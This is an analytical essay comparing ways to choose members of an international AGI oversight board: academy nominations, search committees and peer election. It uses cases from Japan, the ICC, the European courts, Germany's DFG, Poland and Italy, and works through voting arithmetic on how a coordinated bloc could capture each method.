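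The argument for giving governments at least two names is reasonable, but it only supports a right to refuse a nominee for a stated reason. If an academy sends one name and the government cannot refuse it, the academy is the real appointing authority, and its members answer to no electorate. The government may also know something about the nominee that the academy does not, such as a security concern. A right to refuse would address both problems, whereas a second name supplied in advance lets the government pass over a nominee without giving a reason.

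A short list does not limit a government's choice if the government controls who gets onto it. Local groups used to nominate their own representatives to the Hanford Advisory Board, which is not a scientific body but advises on the clean-up of a heavily contaminated nuclear site in Washington State. The Department of Energy took this right away in August 2026, according to Cary, in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*. The White House was due to choose 20 members from 25 applicants. An independent body's list with only 1.25 names per seat would leave the government little choice, but here the federal government decides who serves, and no outside group has to agree.

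The department's manager at Hanford said the change would empower the people who live and work closest to the site, while a local watchdog group called it a power grab. The department made the change on its own, but it could not do the same to the nuclear waste board, because an act of Congress gives the National Academy the right to nominate that board's members. An academy's role on an AGI board would be safest if it were written into the founding treaty, where no single member government could cancel it.

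### Japan refuses six names

The Science Council of Japan came closer to the one-name rule. It had 210 members, half of whom left every three years. Sitting members chose their successors, a practice called co-optation. Under Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Science Council of Japan* (1948), the Prime Minister appointed members on the Council's recommendation. The Council sent one name for each seat, and the Prime Minister confirmed each as a formality, according to The Conversation's *How Japanese research became the centre of a conservative culture war*.

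In 2020 the Council recommended 105 scholars, and Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga appointed 99 of them. No prime minister had refused a nominee under this system before. The Japan Times (2020) reported that the six he left out had all criticised security and anti-conspiracy laws passed under his predecessor, Shinzo Abe. They included specialists in constitutional law, administrative law and the history of political thought, according to Human Rights Now's *The Refusal to Appoint Members of the SCJ is an Unacceptable Violation* (2020). When Suga met the Council's president, Takaaki Kajita, that October, he still gave no explanation.

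Suga's account of his part in the decision changed within three weeks. On 9 October he said he had not seen the full list of 105. Unnamed sources then said that he had known the six names before their exclusion and that a deputy chief cabinet secretary had been involved, according to Arab News' *Suga was aware of six names excluded from SCJ candidates* (2020). On 29 October he told parliament he had made the decision "as the appointer", with diversity in mind, according to Arab News' *Suga acknowledges his decision to reject SCJ nominees* (2020). He complained that the Council had recommended few people from the private sector or the younger generations.

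The complaint may have been fair, but it doesn't explain the refusals, because leaving out six scholars could not by itself add anyone younger or anyone from a company. The complaint also doesn't explain why all six had criticized the same government's legislation. Political disagreement is the most likely explanation, though nobody outside Suga's office can rule out a better one because he never gave reasons for the individual refusals.

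Suga's defenders had a stronger argument, that the Council was a government body and the Prime Minister had the right to veto its members. They added that the six were as free as before to pursue their research. According to an explainer in The Japan Times (2020), people on both sides also criticised how the Council chose its members. If an advisory body spends public money and its members pick their own successors, voters cannot correct it when it becomes complacent or narrow.

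A government can win a majority on a small board just by refusing nominees, even if, like the Prime Minister with the Council's list, it cannot add anyone. That limit seems to make the Prime Minister's power much weaker than an American president's, but it does not prevent a majority. Suppose an academy draws nine names at random from the 60 experts. On average, three will be the bloc's experts and six will not. If the bloc's government refuses four of those six and the seats stay empty, the board has five members, all chosen by the academy, and the bloc's three are a majority.

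Six refusals were far too few to do this to a council of 210. They could still have affected later lists, because the scholars who choose the next candidates know that critics were refused last time. Requiring the academy to replace anyone the government refuses would prevent empty seats, but it would also give the government another candidate to accept or refuse. A better rule would make the government accept or reject the whole list, as the General Assembly did with the UN panel, or would allow it only a few refusals and require it to publish its reasons.

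### From refusing members to supervising the Council

According to The Japan Times, Japan's parliament voted in June 2025 to turn the Science Council of Japan from a state organisation into a special public corporation from October 2026. The Council will then choose its own members without needing the Prime Minister to appoint them, so no future prime minister can refuse its nominees as Suga did in 2020. In this respect, the law makes the Council more independent.

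But the government gets other kinds of influence. Japan Press Weekly (2025), which is linked to the Japanese Communist Party and is not neutral, reports that the Prime Minister will appoint the auditors and evaluators who monitor the Council. An official outline from Japanese Law Translation confirms that the evaluators sit inside the Cabinet Office, on a committee that will give the Council opinions on how the Council assesses its own performance. Six former presidents of the Council, including Kajita, objected to the law in a joint statement.

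According to the same report, a special committee selects the new Council's first members. The Council's president decides who sits on that committee in consultation with academics the Prime Minister has designated. The first selection may well be more open and more broadly based than before, as the official outline says, but it also gives these academics a say when it matters most. Under co-optation, the first members help choose the next ones, who help choose the ones after that, so a government that influences the first selection may not need to interfere in later ones.

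The Science Council of Japan's response was conciliatory, promising to start preparing for the new system and to keep up "effective communication with the government". The Council depends on the state for much of its money, so it has good reason to be polite. That dependence could also make it cautious about nominating someone whom ministers dislike, even though ministers no longer have a formal veto.

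### When a government appoints the nominators

Experts rather than governments also nominate judges to the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states. Under the Court's Statute, each country has a national group of up to four lawyers, which may nominate up to four candidates, no more than two of them from its own country. The Statute recommends that the group first consult its country's highest court, law faculties and legal academies. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council then vote separately, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both.

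For most countries, however, the national group consists of the people the government has named to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which keeps a standing list of arbitrators. The government can renew their six-year terms, and it later votes on the candidates they nominate. The Statute does not stop a group from defying its government, but members who want to be reappointed have a reason to find out whom the government prefers.

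An academy whose members or leaders need government approval would be in much the same position. Its nominations would carry scientific authority, which could make them more useful to the government than nominations it made itself. A treaty that let every country's national academy nominate would therefore give the same right to independent academies and to those that need government approval. It would be better to accept nominations only from academies that elect their own members and leaders without a government veto. This test would be easy to apply using published statutes, but governments whose academies failed it would probably resist it during the negotiations.

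### Could an international academy nominate instead?

An international body of academies could nominate experts on behalf of its members. The International Science Council and the InterAcademy Partnership both have national academies among their members and could take this role. A government that wanted to influence the list would have to win over many foreign academies as well as its own. Nomination by an international body is therefore the most promising version of the method for a multinational board.

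Nomination by scientific academies would not remove governments altogether, because an international body of academies depends partly on governments if its members do. The 1948 Japanese act allowed the Science Council to join international academic organisations, but the Council needed the Prime Minister's approval if joining created new obligations for the government. A government with a similar power could keep its academy out of a nominating body, or threaten to, if membership required the state to pay or to accept the body's nominations.

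National academies can also fund the international bodies that might defend them. Future Earth, an international research network on sustainability, called on Japan's government to respect the Science Council's freedom to choose its members in *Concerns Over Autonomy and Independence of Japan's National Academy* (2023). The statement also acknowledges that the Council is a leading funder of the network's secretariat in Japan. The interests of the network and its funder coincided in this case, but if the government had controlled the Council, the same funding could have discouraged the network from criticising it.

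The voting rules inside the international body would then strongly affect who is nominated. If each academy had one vote, a bloc with many small academies could dominate the nominations. Weighting votes by financial contribution would favour rich countries, and letting a small executive committee choose the names would shift the pressure to whoever elects the committee. The treaty would need to specify one of these arrangements, because a clause that gives nominations to "the international scientific community" leaves the choice to whoever organises that community first.

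Academies also tend to elect people for long records of distinguished research, often late in their careers. This is a particularly serious weakness for AGI, because many of the people who best understand the newest AI systems are young and work for frontier labs. Suga's complaint about the Japanese list would be stronger here, whatever his motives were. If an academy nominated only its own members, the board might be independent of governments but depend on the labs to explain what their systems can do. The academy could avoid this by searching well beyond its membership, but a search committee would then do the work, and someone would have to choose the committee's members.

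## Do independent search committees keep governments from choosing?

Independent search committees can keep governments from choosing, provided that governments neither pick the committee nor appoint people it did not name. Few committees meet both conditions. The committee that finds members for the European Research Council's governing body comes closest. At the International Criminal Court, states set up a committee to find a new prosecutor, widened its shortlist and then elected someone who was not on the original shortlist.

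### How a search committee works

A search committee usually advertises the post and asks people in the field to suggest candidates. It then reads the applications, interviews the strongest candidates, checks their backgrounds and sends a list to the appointing authority. It has no membership of its own to favour, so it may be more likely than an academy to find a young researcher who works outside a university.

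An AGI board can also arrange its own background checks. In the prosecutor search, the court's security section checked references, public sources and criminal records for everyone the committee interviewed. A board that did the same would depend less on national security clearances, but it would still need some help from national authorities because much of the information about candidates is in their home countries.

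The committee's power depends on three rules: who appoints its members, whether it sends a shortlist or a slate, and whether the government may appoint someone the committee did not name. A weakness in one rule can undo the other two. A government that picks the members can get the names it wants without changing the list. If the members are independent but send a long shortlist, the government will probably find someone agreeable on it, as it would on an academy's list. And if the government may appoint someone the committee did not name, it can treat even a slate as advice.

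### Who appoints the committee

The European Research Council awards grants to researchers across Europe. Its Scientific Council of 22 scholars sets the funding strategy, so it governs the organisation rather than only advising it. The European Commission appoints these scholars after an Identification Committee searches for candidates. The Commission also appoints that committee, most recently in May 2026, according to the European Research Council's *Commission appoints leading researchers to identify future ERC Scientific Council members* (2026).

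The Commission could in principle fill the committee with its own allies. The ERC Scientific Council Identification Committee's *Final Report* (2009) names the committee's four members as of January 2009, all senior academics. The committee also has to look for candidates outside the EU institutions. LINO's *Commission seeks candidates for the ERC Scientific Council* (2022) reports that the committee asked organisations representing European researchers for nominations that year and accepted others from research institutions. The European Commission (2026) adds that it has agreed the procedure with the Scientific Council. That agreement makes it harder for the Commission to change the rules for a particular vacancy, but also gives sitting members some influence over how their successors are found.

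National governments have closer ties to the other committees. A seven-member panel, set up under Article 255 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, assesses candidates for judge and advocate-general at the EU courts. National ministers appoint its members, but only on a proposal from the President of the Court of Justice. The members must be former judges of the EU courts, members of national supreme courts or other recognised lawyers. The European Parliament proposes one of the seven.

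A similar panel assesses candidates for the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. Governments appoint all of the panel's seven members. For the International Criminal Court, the Bureau, which is the member states' executive committee, appointed a search committee of five diplomats and a panel of five independent experts to assist it. Non-governmental organisations later questioned why all five committee members were diplomats and asked for a bigger role for the experts.

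The best evidence of how governments shape committees comes from individual countries. Each government proposes a list of three candidates for the human rights court, usually after a national selection procedure. The panel reviews these procedures, without naming the countries, in the Council of Europe's *Sixth activity report for the attention of the Committee of Ministers* (2025). It had concerns about at least 15 of the 35 lists it examined between July 2022 and June 2025.

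In one country, ministers and senior officials made up almost the entire selection body. In another, a new government replaced several experts with a reputation for impartiality. Elsewhere, a judicial body assessed the written applications, but a commission of officials from the President's office held the interviews and changed the selection. In one procedure, interviewers asked candidates about past political demonstrations and constitutional amendments. One government barred dual nationals, which excluded experienced people before any committee could consider them.

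In one case, so few people applied that the government had to call for candidates a second time. The panel suspected that qualified lawyers had not applied because they thought the government already had favourites. Even if a committee chooses fairly, a reputation for bias may leave it with a weak list of applicants that excludes the people the government would most like to avoid.

Some governments improved their procedures. After the panel criticised a selection committee made up almost entirely of ministers and officials, one country replaced it with a group from the judiciary, the legal profession and human rights institutions, and issued a new call for candidates. Outside review can make a national committee more independent, at least when the government wants its candidates accepted.

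### Choosing candidates and vetoing them

The European Research Council's committee appears to send the Commission a slate with one name for each seat, which leaves the Commission no longer list from which to pick its favourites. The Commission set up the committee that reported in 2009 to identify three new members for it to appoint. In 2014 two sitting members turned down an extension the committee had proposed, so it set out to find two new ones, according to the European Research Council's *Standing Identification Committee for ERC Scientific Council 2014* (2014).

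It is less clear whether the Commission must accept those names. The European Commission's *Statement on methodology* describes the appointments as made "on the basis of" the search. That wording gives the committee an important role but doesn't explicitly forbid the Commission to refuse a name or ask for another. An AGI treaty would need to settle whether the appointing body can refuse names, because a body that could do so repeatedly would in effect be choosing from a shortlist again.

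The two judicial panels have a weaker role. A government names its candidates, and the panel only gives an opinion on whether they are fit for the job. The Article 255 Panel's *Seventh Activity Report* (2022) states that choosing between several candidates is not the panel's task.

Even so, the Article 255 panel has turned down many people. By the end of February 2026 it had given 313 opinions, 36 of them negative, according to its *Committee 255 Work*. It rejected 22% of candidates for a first term and no one in the 150 cases of renewal. The first-term rejection rate has not fallen as governments have learned what the panel wants. The panel that sat from 2022 to 2026 rejected eight of 33 first-term candidates, or 24%.

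Governments may legally disregard the panel's opinions, but Agence Europe's *Since 2010, the Article 255 Committee has issued an unfavourable opinion* (2020) reported that they had always followed them, and the panel's report of February 2022 recorded the same. One likely reason is that the governments make the appointments together. A government whose candidate received an unfavourable opinion would have to persuade the others to overlook it, who have little to gain from that.

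Even with a 22% rejection rate, a government can fully control who fills its seat. In the example of 60 experts, all 20 of the bloc's experts meet the published criteria, so a panel that tests only competence would have to pass them all. If it wrongly rejected a few, the bloc could nominate others from the 20 until one passed. The panel would keep out unqualified loyalists, much as an academy does, but it couldn't put forward any of the 40 independent-minded experts.

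A panel can do more if it also tests independence. The human rights panel does this through the requirement that judges be of "high moral character", and in 2022–2025 it gave a negative opinion in one case because of an apparent lack of independence from the nominating government. Such findings are rare. The panel explains that they are difficult to make because it doesn't interview candidates and often cannot tell why excellent people are missing from a list, which it calls a "blind spot".

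The human rights panel also has a parliament to back up its opinions. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, elects one judge from each government's list of three. Between 2022 and 2025, the panel found 12 of 73 candidates unqualified. Four governments kept rejected candidates on their lists, and the Assembly refused all four lists. But the Assembly accepted the list in one of three earlier cases that the panel's former chair describes in an appendix to the same report.

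This arrangement gives governments a reason to follow an advisory opinion, because a government that ignores it may have to start again. On an AGI board, a separate body could likewise refuse to confirm anyone the vetting panel had rejected. That body would have to be independent of the nominating governments, or they could confirm one another's candidates.

### How states reopened the prosecutor search

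The International Criminal Court's member states elect its prosecutor. The court's elections had long suffered from secrecy and political deals, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Insights and Recommendations for Future ICC Prosecutorial Elections* (2021). In April 2019 the Bureau of the court's Assembly of States Parties tried to improve them by creating the search committee and its expert panel. The Assembly's *Report by the facilitators on the third election of the Prosecutor* (2022) describes the result in detail.

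The committee reviewed 89 applications, interviewed 14 people and sent an unranked shortlist of four on 30 June 2020. It could have named up to six, but it had to decide by consensus, and only four candidates had the support of all five members. Any one of the diplomats on the committee could therefore keep a candidate off the list.

The states didn't unite behind any of the four candidates. In November the Bureau changed the process, and the committee supplied appraisals of five more. All nine appeared at hearings. Four rounds of consultations followed, but the states still didn't agree on anyone. Throughout the search, they had kept their right under the court's founding treaty to make formal nominations. They then used it to nominate four people.

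On 12 February 2021, the States Parties elected the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court by secret ballot. Karim Khan of the United Kingdom, who had not been on the original shortlist, led the first round with 59 votes to 47 for Fergal Gaynor of Ireland (Assembly of States Parties, *Elected Prosecutor*, 2021), but he needed 62 to win. He won the second round with 72 (JusticeInfo, *British lawyer Karim Khan elected Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court*).

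The committee could not require states to choose from its list. Its shortlisted candidates also needed a state's nomination to appear on the ballot. Adding names gave governments more choice. In the calculation used for academies' lists, the chance that at least one candidate belongs to the bloc rises from 81% with four names to 98% with nine.

The states did have reasons to reopen the search. Many thought four names were too few for a balanced choice, and people involved in the process agreed. No single government chose Khan, since he needed a majority of the states voting. The committee and its experts had also given the states assessments of the candidates and some public discussion of their merits. So the search probably gave governments better information, but they still made the decision.

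The member states removed Khan in July 2026 after finding that he had committed serious misconduct, which he denies. The allegations concern a junior lawyer at the court, so they are poor evidence of whether the committee's original four candidates were better choices. Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation* reports that his successor is not expected before 2027. Several states had already recommended that nobody be allowed to change the committee's list in future. Others consider their right to nominate candidates inalienable, and they would probably object to a fixed list for an AGI board too if its treaty gave them that right.

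| Body | Who appoints the committee or panel | What it sends | Can others go outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | The European Commission | Apparently one name for each seat | The published wording leaves this open. |
| EU courts | National ministers, on a proposal from the President of the Court of Justice | An opinion on a government's candidate | Yes, but governments had followed every opinion up to February 2022. |
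| European Court of Human Rights | National governments | An opinion on a government's three candidates | Yes, but the Assembly rejected all four lists that ignored the panel in 2022–2025. |
| International Criminal Court | The member states' Bureau | A shortlist of four for one post | Yes, and the states did. |

### Ten votes against ten

Governments and an independent official could also each choose some of the committee's members. Under the UN draft of May 2025, as CADE described it, states would elect ten members of a 20-person committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. If decisions need a simple majority of 11 votes, neither group can appoint anyone without at least one vote from the other, and either group can block a candidate by voting together.

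This even split favours whichever half is more united. Suppose the ten members elected by states agree on their votes beforehand, while the Secretary-General's ten decide independently. The states' half then needs only one more vote for any candidate it likes. The other ten could unanimously back a highly qualified scientist and still fail if the states' half objected.

The table shows how often the united half would get its candidate appointed if the other ten members decided independently and were all equally likely to support that candidate.

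| Chance that each of the other ten agrees | 11 of 20 votes needed | 14 of 20 votes needed | Majority needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% | 38% |

If half the committee votes together, its candidate has a 65% chance of winning under a simple majority, even when hardly any of the other members would support that candidate. A two-thirds majority makes this much harder because the united half needs four allies to reach 14 votes. Requiring a majority in each half is stricter still. Under either rule, the united half can still block any candidate, and under the two-thirds rule any seven members can.

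If the Secretary-General's appointees also voted together, the two halves would have to bargain. They might divide the seats equally, with each half accepting the other's names. In the running example, the bloc's experts make up a third of the pool. If the bloc controlled the states' half, this deal would give them about half the seats on the board. If the two halves failed to agree, the seats would stay empty, and the half that minded this less would have the stronger position. A government with a large AGI programme of its own might not mind if the oversight board could not meet.

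States often disagree, as the prosecutor search showed, so the ten members they elected would seldom all want the same candidate. But blocking a candidate takes less agreement. Governments that compete in AI might still share an interest in excluding an expert who wanted to inspect military projects.

Giving states fewer seats would weaken the veto directly. If states elected six of the 20 members, governments would still have a substantial voice on the committee, but their six members would need the support of four independent members to block a candidate and five to appoint one.

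### Who holds the committee to account?

A common objection to search committees is that they move the choice from governments, which voters can remove, to a small circle of unelected insiders, who may then favour people like themselves. The EU courts give some grounds for this worry. The President of the Court of Justice proposes the members of the panel that assesses candidates for that court, and the court's former judges may sit on the panel. In December 2025 the Council of the European Union (2025) appointed Vassilios Skouris, a former President of the Court of Justice, to lead the panel.

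Such a circle can also add its own requirements. In AsktheEU's *Opinions of the 255 Committee on the suitability of the candidates*, a law professor complained that the Article 255 panel had turned down candidates for having too few years of professional experience, although no law or vacancy notice set a minimum. The professor asked for the panel's opinions to be made public. AsktheEU's *Article 255 Panel Opinions on Judicial Appointments* records that the Council of the EU refused a similar request from the campaign group Access Info Europe and a university law clinic.

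Long experience is a reasonable requirement for a judge, but requiring it on an AGI board could exclude the young researchers whom academies also tend to miss. The human rights panel acknowledges that many of the academics and other lawyers it rejected were excellent experts who were too early in their careers.

Published criteria are a partial answer. The first committee for the European Research Council set out its main criteria in an interim report, according to CORDIS's *Committee sets out criteria for selection of ERC governing council*. The human rights panel believes that governments have sent better candidates since it explained its standards, although it is judging its own work. When criteria are known in advance, a rejected candidate can object if the committee has applied a rule nobody agreed to. Criteria are less useful when hundreds of people qualify and the committee has to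 choose nine.

The committee should also have to give reasons for that choice. The human rights panel explains its negative opinions to both the government and the Assembly. The experts in the prosecutor search suggested a checklist for explaining why each candidate had or had not made the shortlist. Full publication could embarrass unsuccessful applicants and discourage good people from applying, which is a fair argument for some confidentiality. But a committee can still publish its reasons for choosing the winners and an anonymous summary of why others failed. The human rights panel already publishes its criticisms of national procedures in this form, at the governments' request.

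Fixed terms prevent the same group from choosing indefinitely. Members of the Article 255 panel serve four years and members of the human rights panel three, and both may serve a second term. Allowing a second term is a weakness, because the governments whose candidates the members assess also decide whether to reappoint them. In July 2026 governments reappointed three members of the human rights panel, according to the Council of Europe's *Advisory Panel of Experts on Candidates for Election as Judge* (2026). Nothing suggests that these three had been lenient, but a single longer term would remove the incentive to be.

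With these safeguards, governments could hold an AGI search committee accountable for its methods by revising the criteria for future searches, without having a say over individual candidates. They would still need to agree on who appoints the committee, since a new international project has no equivalent of the European Commission to do it. Experts in the field could elect the committee, but they could then elect the board directly.

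## Does election by fellow experts keep governments from choosing?

Peer election lets experts make the appointment themselves, which academies and search committees can rarely do. A government can still influence the result through the rules on who may vote, or by directing a minority who vote as a bloc while the other voters don't coordinate. Under the simplest voting system, a third of the voters can then take every seat. Proportional voting prevents this, but it can't stop politicians from abolishing the election, as Poland's parliament did for its judicial council in 2017.

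### Who gets to vote

Someone has to decide who counts as a fellow expert. For AGI, the voters could be authors of published AI research, members of scientific academies, staff of the public institutes that test AI for safety, or employees of AI labs.

If authors voted, China would probably have the most votes. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted in 2024 and 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and found that China had overtaken every other region as the largest contributor. Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among the 2025 authors, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers at a global AI conference, and the United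 States for about 32%.

These shares count papers rather than people, and details of the voting rules could change the balance among voters. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, so requiring voters to hold a doctorate would exclude many of them. If the treaty gave each country a share of the votes, it would also have to specify whether researchers vote with their country of citizenship or the country where they work. That choice would determine whether Chinese researchers working in the United States count as Chinese or American voters. Around 90% of those who went there for a doctorate have historically stayed long term, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

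If authors of papers are the voters, the electorate also grows with research spending. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, 38% more than the year before, and accepted 5,290. A government that paid for more papers, or encouraged longer author lists, could add voters without breaking any rule.

The alternatives have their own biases. Governments run most of the safety institutes and could add voters by hiring more staff. Lab employees may understand the newest systems best, but most would probably vote from China and the United States, since AI World finds that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape cutting-edge AI research.

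| Electorate | Who starts with an advantage | How a government could gain votes |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI research | China, then the United States, and large universities | Pay for more papers. |
| Academy members | Senior academics, and countries with large academies | Press academies that need its approval to elect its allies. |
| Safety institute staff | Countries with large public institutes | Hire more staff. |
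| Lab employees | The United States and China, and the largest companies | Lean on companies that need its licences or contracts. |

A cap on winners from each country, like the UN panel's limit of two, would only partly correct these biases. It would stop the largest national group of voters from filling the board with people from their own country, but that group could still decide which foreigners won.

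### How a third of the voters can win every seat

Suppose the 60 experts in the running example elect nine board members from among themselves. Each expert has nine votes and can give each candidate at most one, and the nine candidates with the most votes win. If 31 experts vote for the same nine candidates, each of those candidates gets at least 31 votes. No other candidate can get more than 29, so the bloc fills all nine seats with barely half the votes.

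The 20 experts whom the bloc directs can do the same if the other 40 fail to coordinate. The bloc's nine candidates get 20 votes each. The other 40 experts have 360 votes, twice as many as the bloc, but if they spread them evenly over their own members, each member gets only nine. At least 21 of the 40 have to vote for the same person to be sure of winning even one seat.

In practice, the 40 would agree on a few famous names. If they all voted for the same three people and scattered their other votes, those three would win easily, but the bloc would take the other six seats, a two-thirds majority. If the 40 instead spread their votes evenly over 17 candidates or fewer, each candidate would get at least 21 votes, and the bloc would win nothing. The result therefore depends much more on which side is organised than on which side is larger.

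A ranked ballot reduces this dependence. Each voter has a single vote and lists candidates in order of preference. The vote goes to the voter's first choice, and moves to the next if that candidate already has enough votes to win or has been eliminated with too few. With 60 voters and nine seats, seven votes are enough to win, because ten candidates cannot all reach seven. The bloc's 20 votes secure two seats, and the six left over are normally enough for a third. The other 40 voters don't need to agree on names in advance, because their votes transfer to their strongest candidates during the count, provided they rank enough of one another.

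Another option, cumulative voting, lets voters give several of their nine votes to the same candidate. This protects an organised minority, but it doesn't help voters who scatter their votes.

| Voting system | Seats for a bloc of 20 if the other 40 scatter | Seats for a bloc of 31 if the other 29 are organised |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, one per candidate | 9 | 9 |
| Nine votes, several allowed per candidate | 9 | 5 |
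| One transferable vote, with candidates ranked | 3 | 5 |

Under a ranked ballot, a bloc with a third of the voters gets about a third of the seats. The system can't correct for an electorate that already favours the bloc, so the rules on who may vote matter even more.

The ballot also has to be secret, because a government can direct experts reliably only if it can check how they voted. The organisers should publish only the totals from each round of counting, since individual ballots could reveal how experts voted even with the names removed. Nine candidates can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so a government could assign each of its experts a different order and then look for it among the published ballots.

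### Germany's elected review boards

Peer election can evidently work on a large scale. The German Research Foundation (DFG) has researchers elect the boards that assess applications for its grants. In the 2023 election, 54,068 of about 150,000 eligible researchers (36%) voted, choosing among 1,631 candidates for 649 places on 49 boards (DFG, 2023).

The DFG's *Election Regulations for the Election of the Members of the Review Boards* (2025) set out the procedure for the next election, in 2027. Voters need a doctorate or a professorship and must be active in academic research. Researchers outside the DFG's member organisations can vote only if their institution is public or non-profit and lets them publish freely. An AGI board that copied this last rule would exclude employees of commercial labs and of secret government programmes. That would protect the electorate from pressure by those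 employers, but it would also exclude many of the people who have worked on the most advanced systems.

Each voter has six votes and may give up to three to one candidate. But voters can choose only from a list drawn up by others. Research organisations, approved learned societies and a donors' association nominate candidates, and the DFG's Senate approves the final list, which normally has two or three names per seat. If there are too many nominees, those with the most nominations go through, and a random draw settles any ties for the last places. The Senate can also add names.

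National ministers have no role in these steps. According to the DFG, its General Assembly elects 36 of the 39 senators, and the other three hold their seats as presidents of research organisations. A list with more names than seats is much less dangerous here than in appointments to the American nuclear waste board, because thousands of researchers, not one president, choose from it. If a member leaves early, the candidate with the next highest vote takes over, so nobody can influence the board by leaving the seat empty.

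Learned societies do campaign for candidates. VHB (2023), an association of business academics, promoted its own candidates in five subject areas and endorsed those of the economists' association, the Verein für Socialpolitik, in two more. The Verein's *2023 DFG Review Board Election* (2023) later listed the winners that the association had proposed. Such campaigns help voters who don't know the candidates, and each society is promoting its discipline rather than a government. But they also show how easily an organised group can send its members a list of recommended names when nearly two-thirds of the electorate doesn't vote.

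The German boards are weaker evidence on whether an election can withstand a government determined to influence it, since few ministers care who assesses grant applications in fields such as accounting. An AGI board would attract far more interference, including attacks on the voting system. In the DFG's 2023 election, a display error affected one of the four ways to search for candidates, and the DFG had to extend voting by a few hours and investigate the effect on the results. If a similar error occurred in an election to an AGI board, the losing side would suspect sabotage, which several governments would be able to carry out.

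### Poland's parliament takes over the vote

Governments care much more about who selects judges. In many European countries, a judicial council recommends judges for appointment or promotion, and the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)12* (2010) sets a standard for who sits on these councils. According to a summary by Pravo-Justice, a European project on justice reform, at least half of the members should be judges "chosen by their peers from all levels of the judiciary". The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also recommends that judges elect or appoint the judicial members of these councils. Politicians may choose some of the other members, which adds a democratic element to peer election.

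In Poland, the president cannot appoint a judge without the judicial council's approval. Fifteen of the council's 25 members are judges. Judges used to choose these 15, but in late 2017 the ruling Law and Justice party gave the choice to politicians, according to naTemat's *Sejm wybrał członków KRS, ale najpierw awantura. Nagle padł cytat z... Dumbledore'a*. The article also reports that the European network of judicial councils suspended Poland in 2018 because politics had taken over the council.

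The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, then chose the judicial members in 2018 and 2022. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights criticised the arrangement for politicising the council, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm wybrał sędziów do KRS. Pierwsza taka sytuacja od 2018 r*. The EU court also ruled that a disciplinary chamber of Poland's Supreme Court was not independent enough, and Poland replaced the chamber in 2022. But many judges in the new chamber also got their posts through the restructured council, so the dispute continues (Harper, 2026, *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*).

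The rulings did not restore election by judges. A new government tried to change the law, but President Karol Nawrocki blocked it. The governing coalition instead promised to take account of a nationwide vote by judges, and on 15 May 2026 the Sejm approved a list of 15 members by 235 votes to 18. Thirteen of them had the support of judges' assemblies, according to Dziennik.pl's *Sejm wybrał nowych członków KRS. PiS zbojkotowało głosowanie*. Opposition parties had put forward the other two, one of them a former deputy justice minister, because the law requires at least one candidate from every parliamentary group. The judges' vote had no legal force, so a future majority could ignore such a vote.

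Law and Justice objected that citizens should have more influence over the courts through their representatives, and warned of rule by judges. This concern is serious, particularly for an AGI board whose decisions would affect everyone. It is a reason to give elected politicians some of the seats, as the European standard allows, but not to let them choose the experts' representatives as well.

The Sejm has since voted 231 to 200 to annul the council's appointment motions from 2018 to May 2026, according to UA.News' *Polish Sejm approves law on judges’ status*. If the law takes effect, most of the affected judges will return to their previous posts. Similarly, a lab that disliked an AGI board's safety ruling could argue that the board's members had never been validly chosen.

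### Factions in Italy

Italian judges and prosecutors still elect most of their council, choosing 20 members while parliament chooses another ten. More than 9,000 of them were eligible to vote in October 2026. Italy's voters had rejected a reform that would have replaced the judges' election with a lottery, according to Adnkronos' *Csm, magistrati al voto per eleggere i venti nuovi togati*.

Organised factions with different political leanings dominate the election. The progressive group AreaDg chose its nine candidates after 20 assemblies and a primary, according to IlFaroOnline's *Rinnovo Csm, oltre 9mila magistrati al voto per eleggere 20 togati* (2026). Avvenire's *Ecco il nuovo Csm* (2026) reports that factions won 19 of the 20 seats. Cosimo Ferri won the other seat as an independent, but he had once led a faction and served as a junior justice minister.

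Factions give voters information they need, since few judges can know more than 60 candidates personally. They also prevent votes from scattering. In the contest for two seats reserved for the highest court, the winners had 1,759 and 1,710 votes, while Salvatore Casciaro of the moderate faction Magistratura Indipendente lost with 1,704. A rival moderate took nearly 1,000 votes, according to Il Riformista's *Elezioni Csm a trazione progressista*. A ranked ballot would probably have transferred many of those votes to Casciaro.

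Factions can also give a government someone to bargain with. Domani's *Mattarella fissa la data* reports that seven of parliament's ten choices for the outgoing council came from the centre-right, which also governs the country. Il Giornale's *Voto al Csm, c'è l'ombra dei candidati extra-correnti* reports that they formed an alliance with the moderate judges. The alliance had 15 votes, half of those held by elected members, before it broke up. Il Giornale is critical of the left-wing factions, but its figure fits the number of seats each group held. On an AGI board that mixed state delegates with elected experts, governments could look for allies in the same way.

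Under the simplest voting system, the 40 independent-minded experts have to organise to stop the bloc from taking every seat, but they may then acquire leaders whom a government can court. A ranked ballot reduces this risk because they need less organisation to win their share of the seats.

### When the voters are also candidates

An expert who wants a seat has a reason not to vote for strong rivals. One vote hardly matters when 150,000 researchers are voting, but it could decide a seat when there are only 60 voters. Theorists who study impartial selection look for rules under which nobody's vote can affect their own chance of winning.

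*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that when the number of seats is fixed and there are fewer seats than candidates, an impartial rule must use chance to be satisfactory. Without chance, every such rule sometimes fills all the seats with people who received no votes, even though someone else received some.

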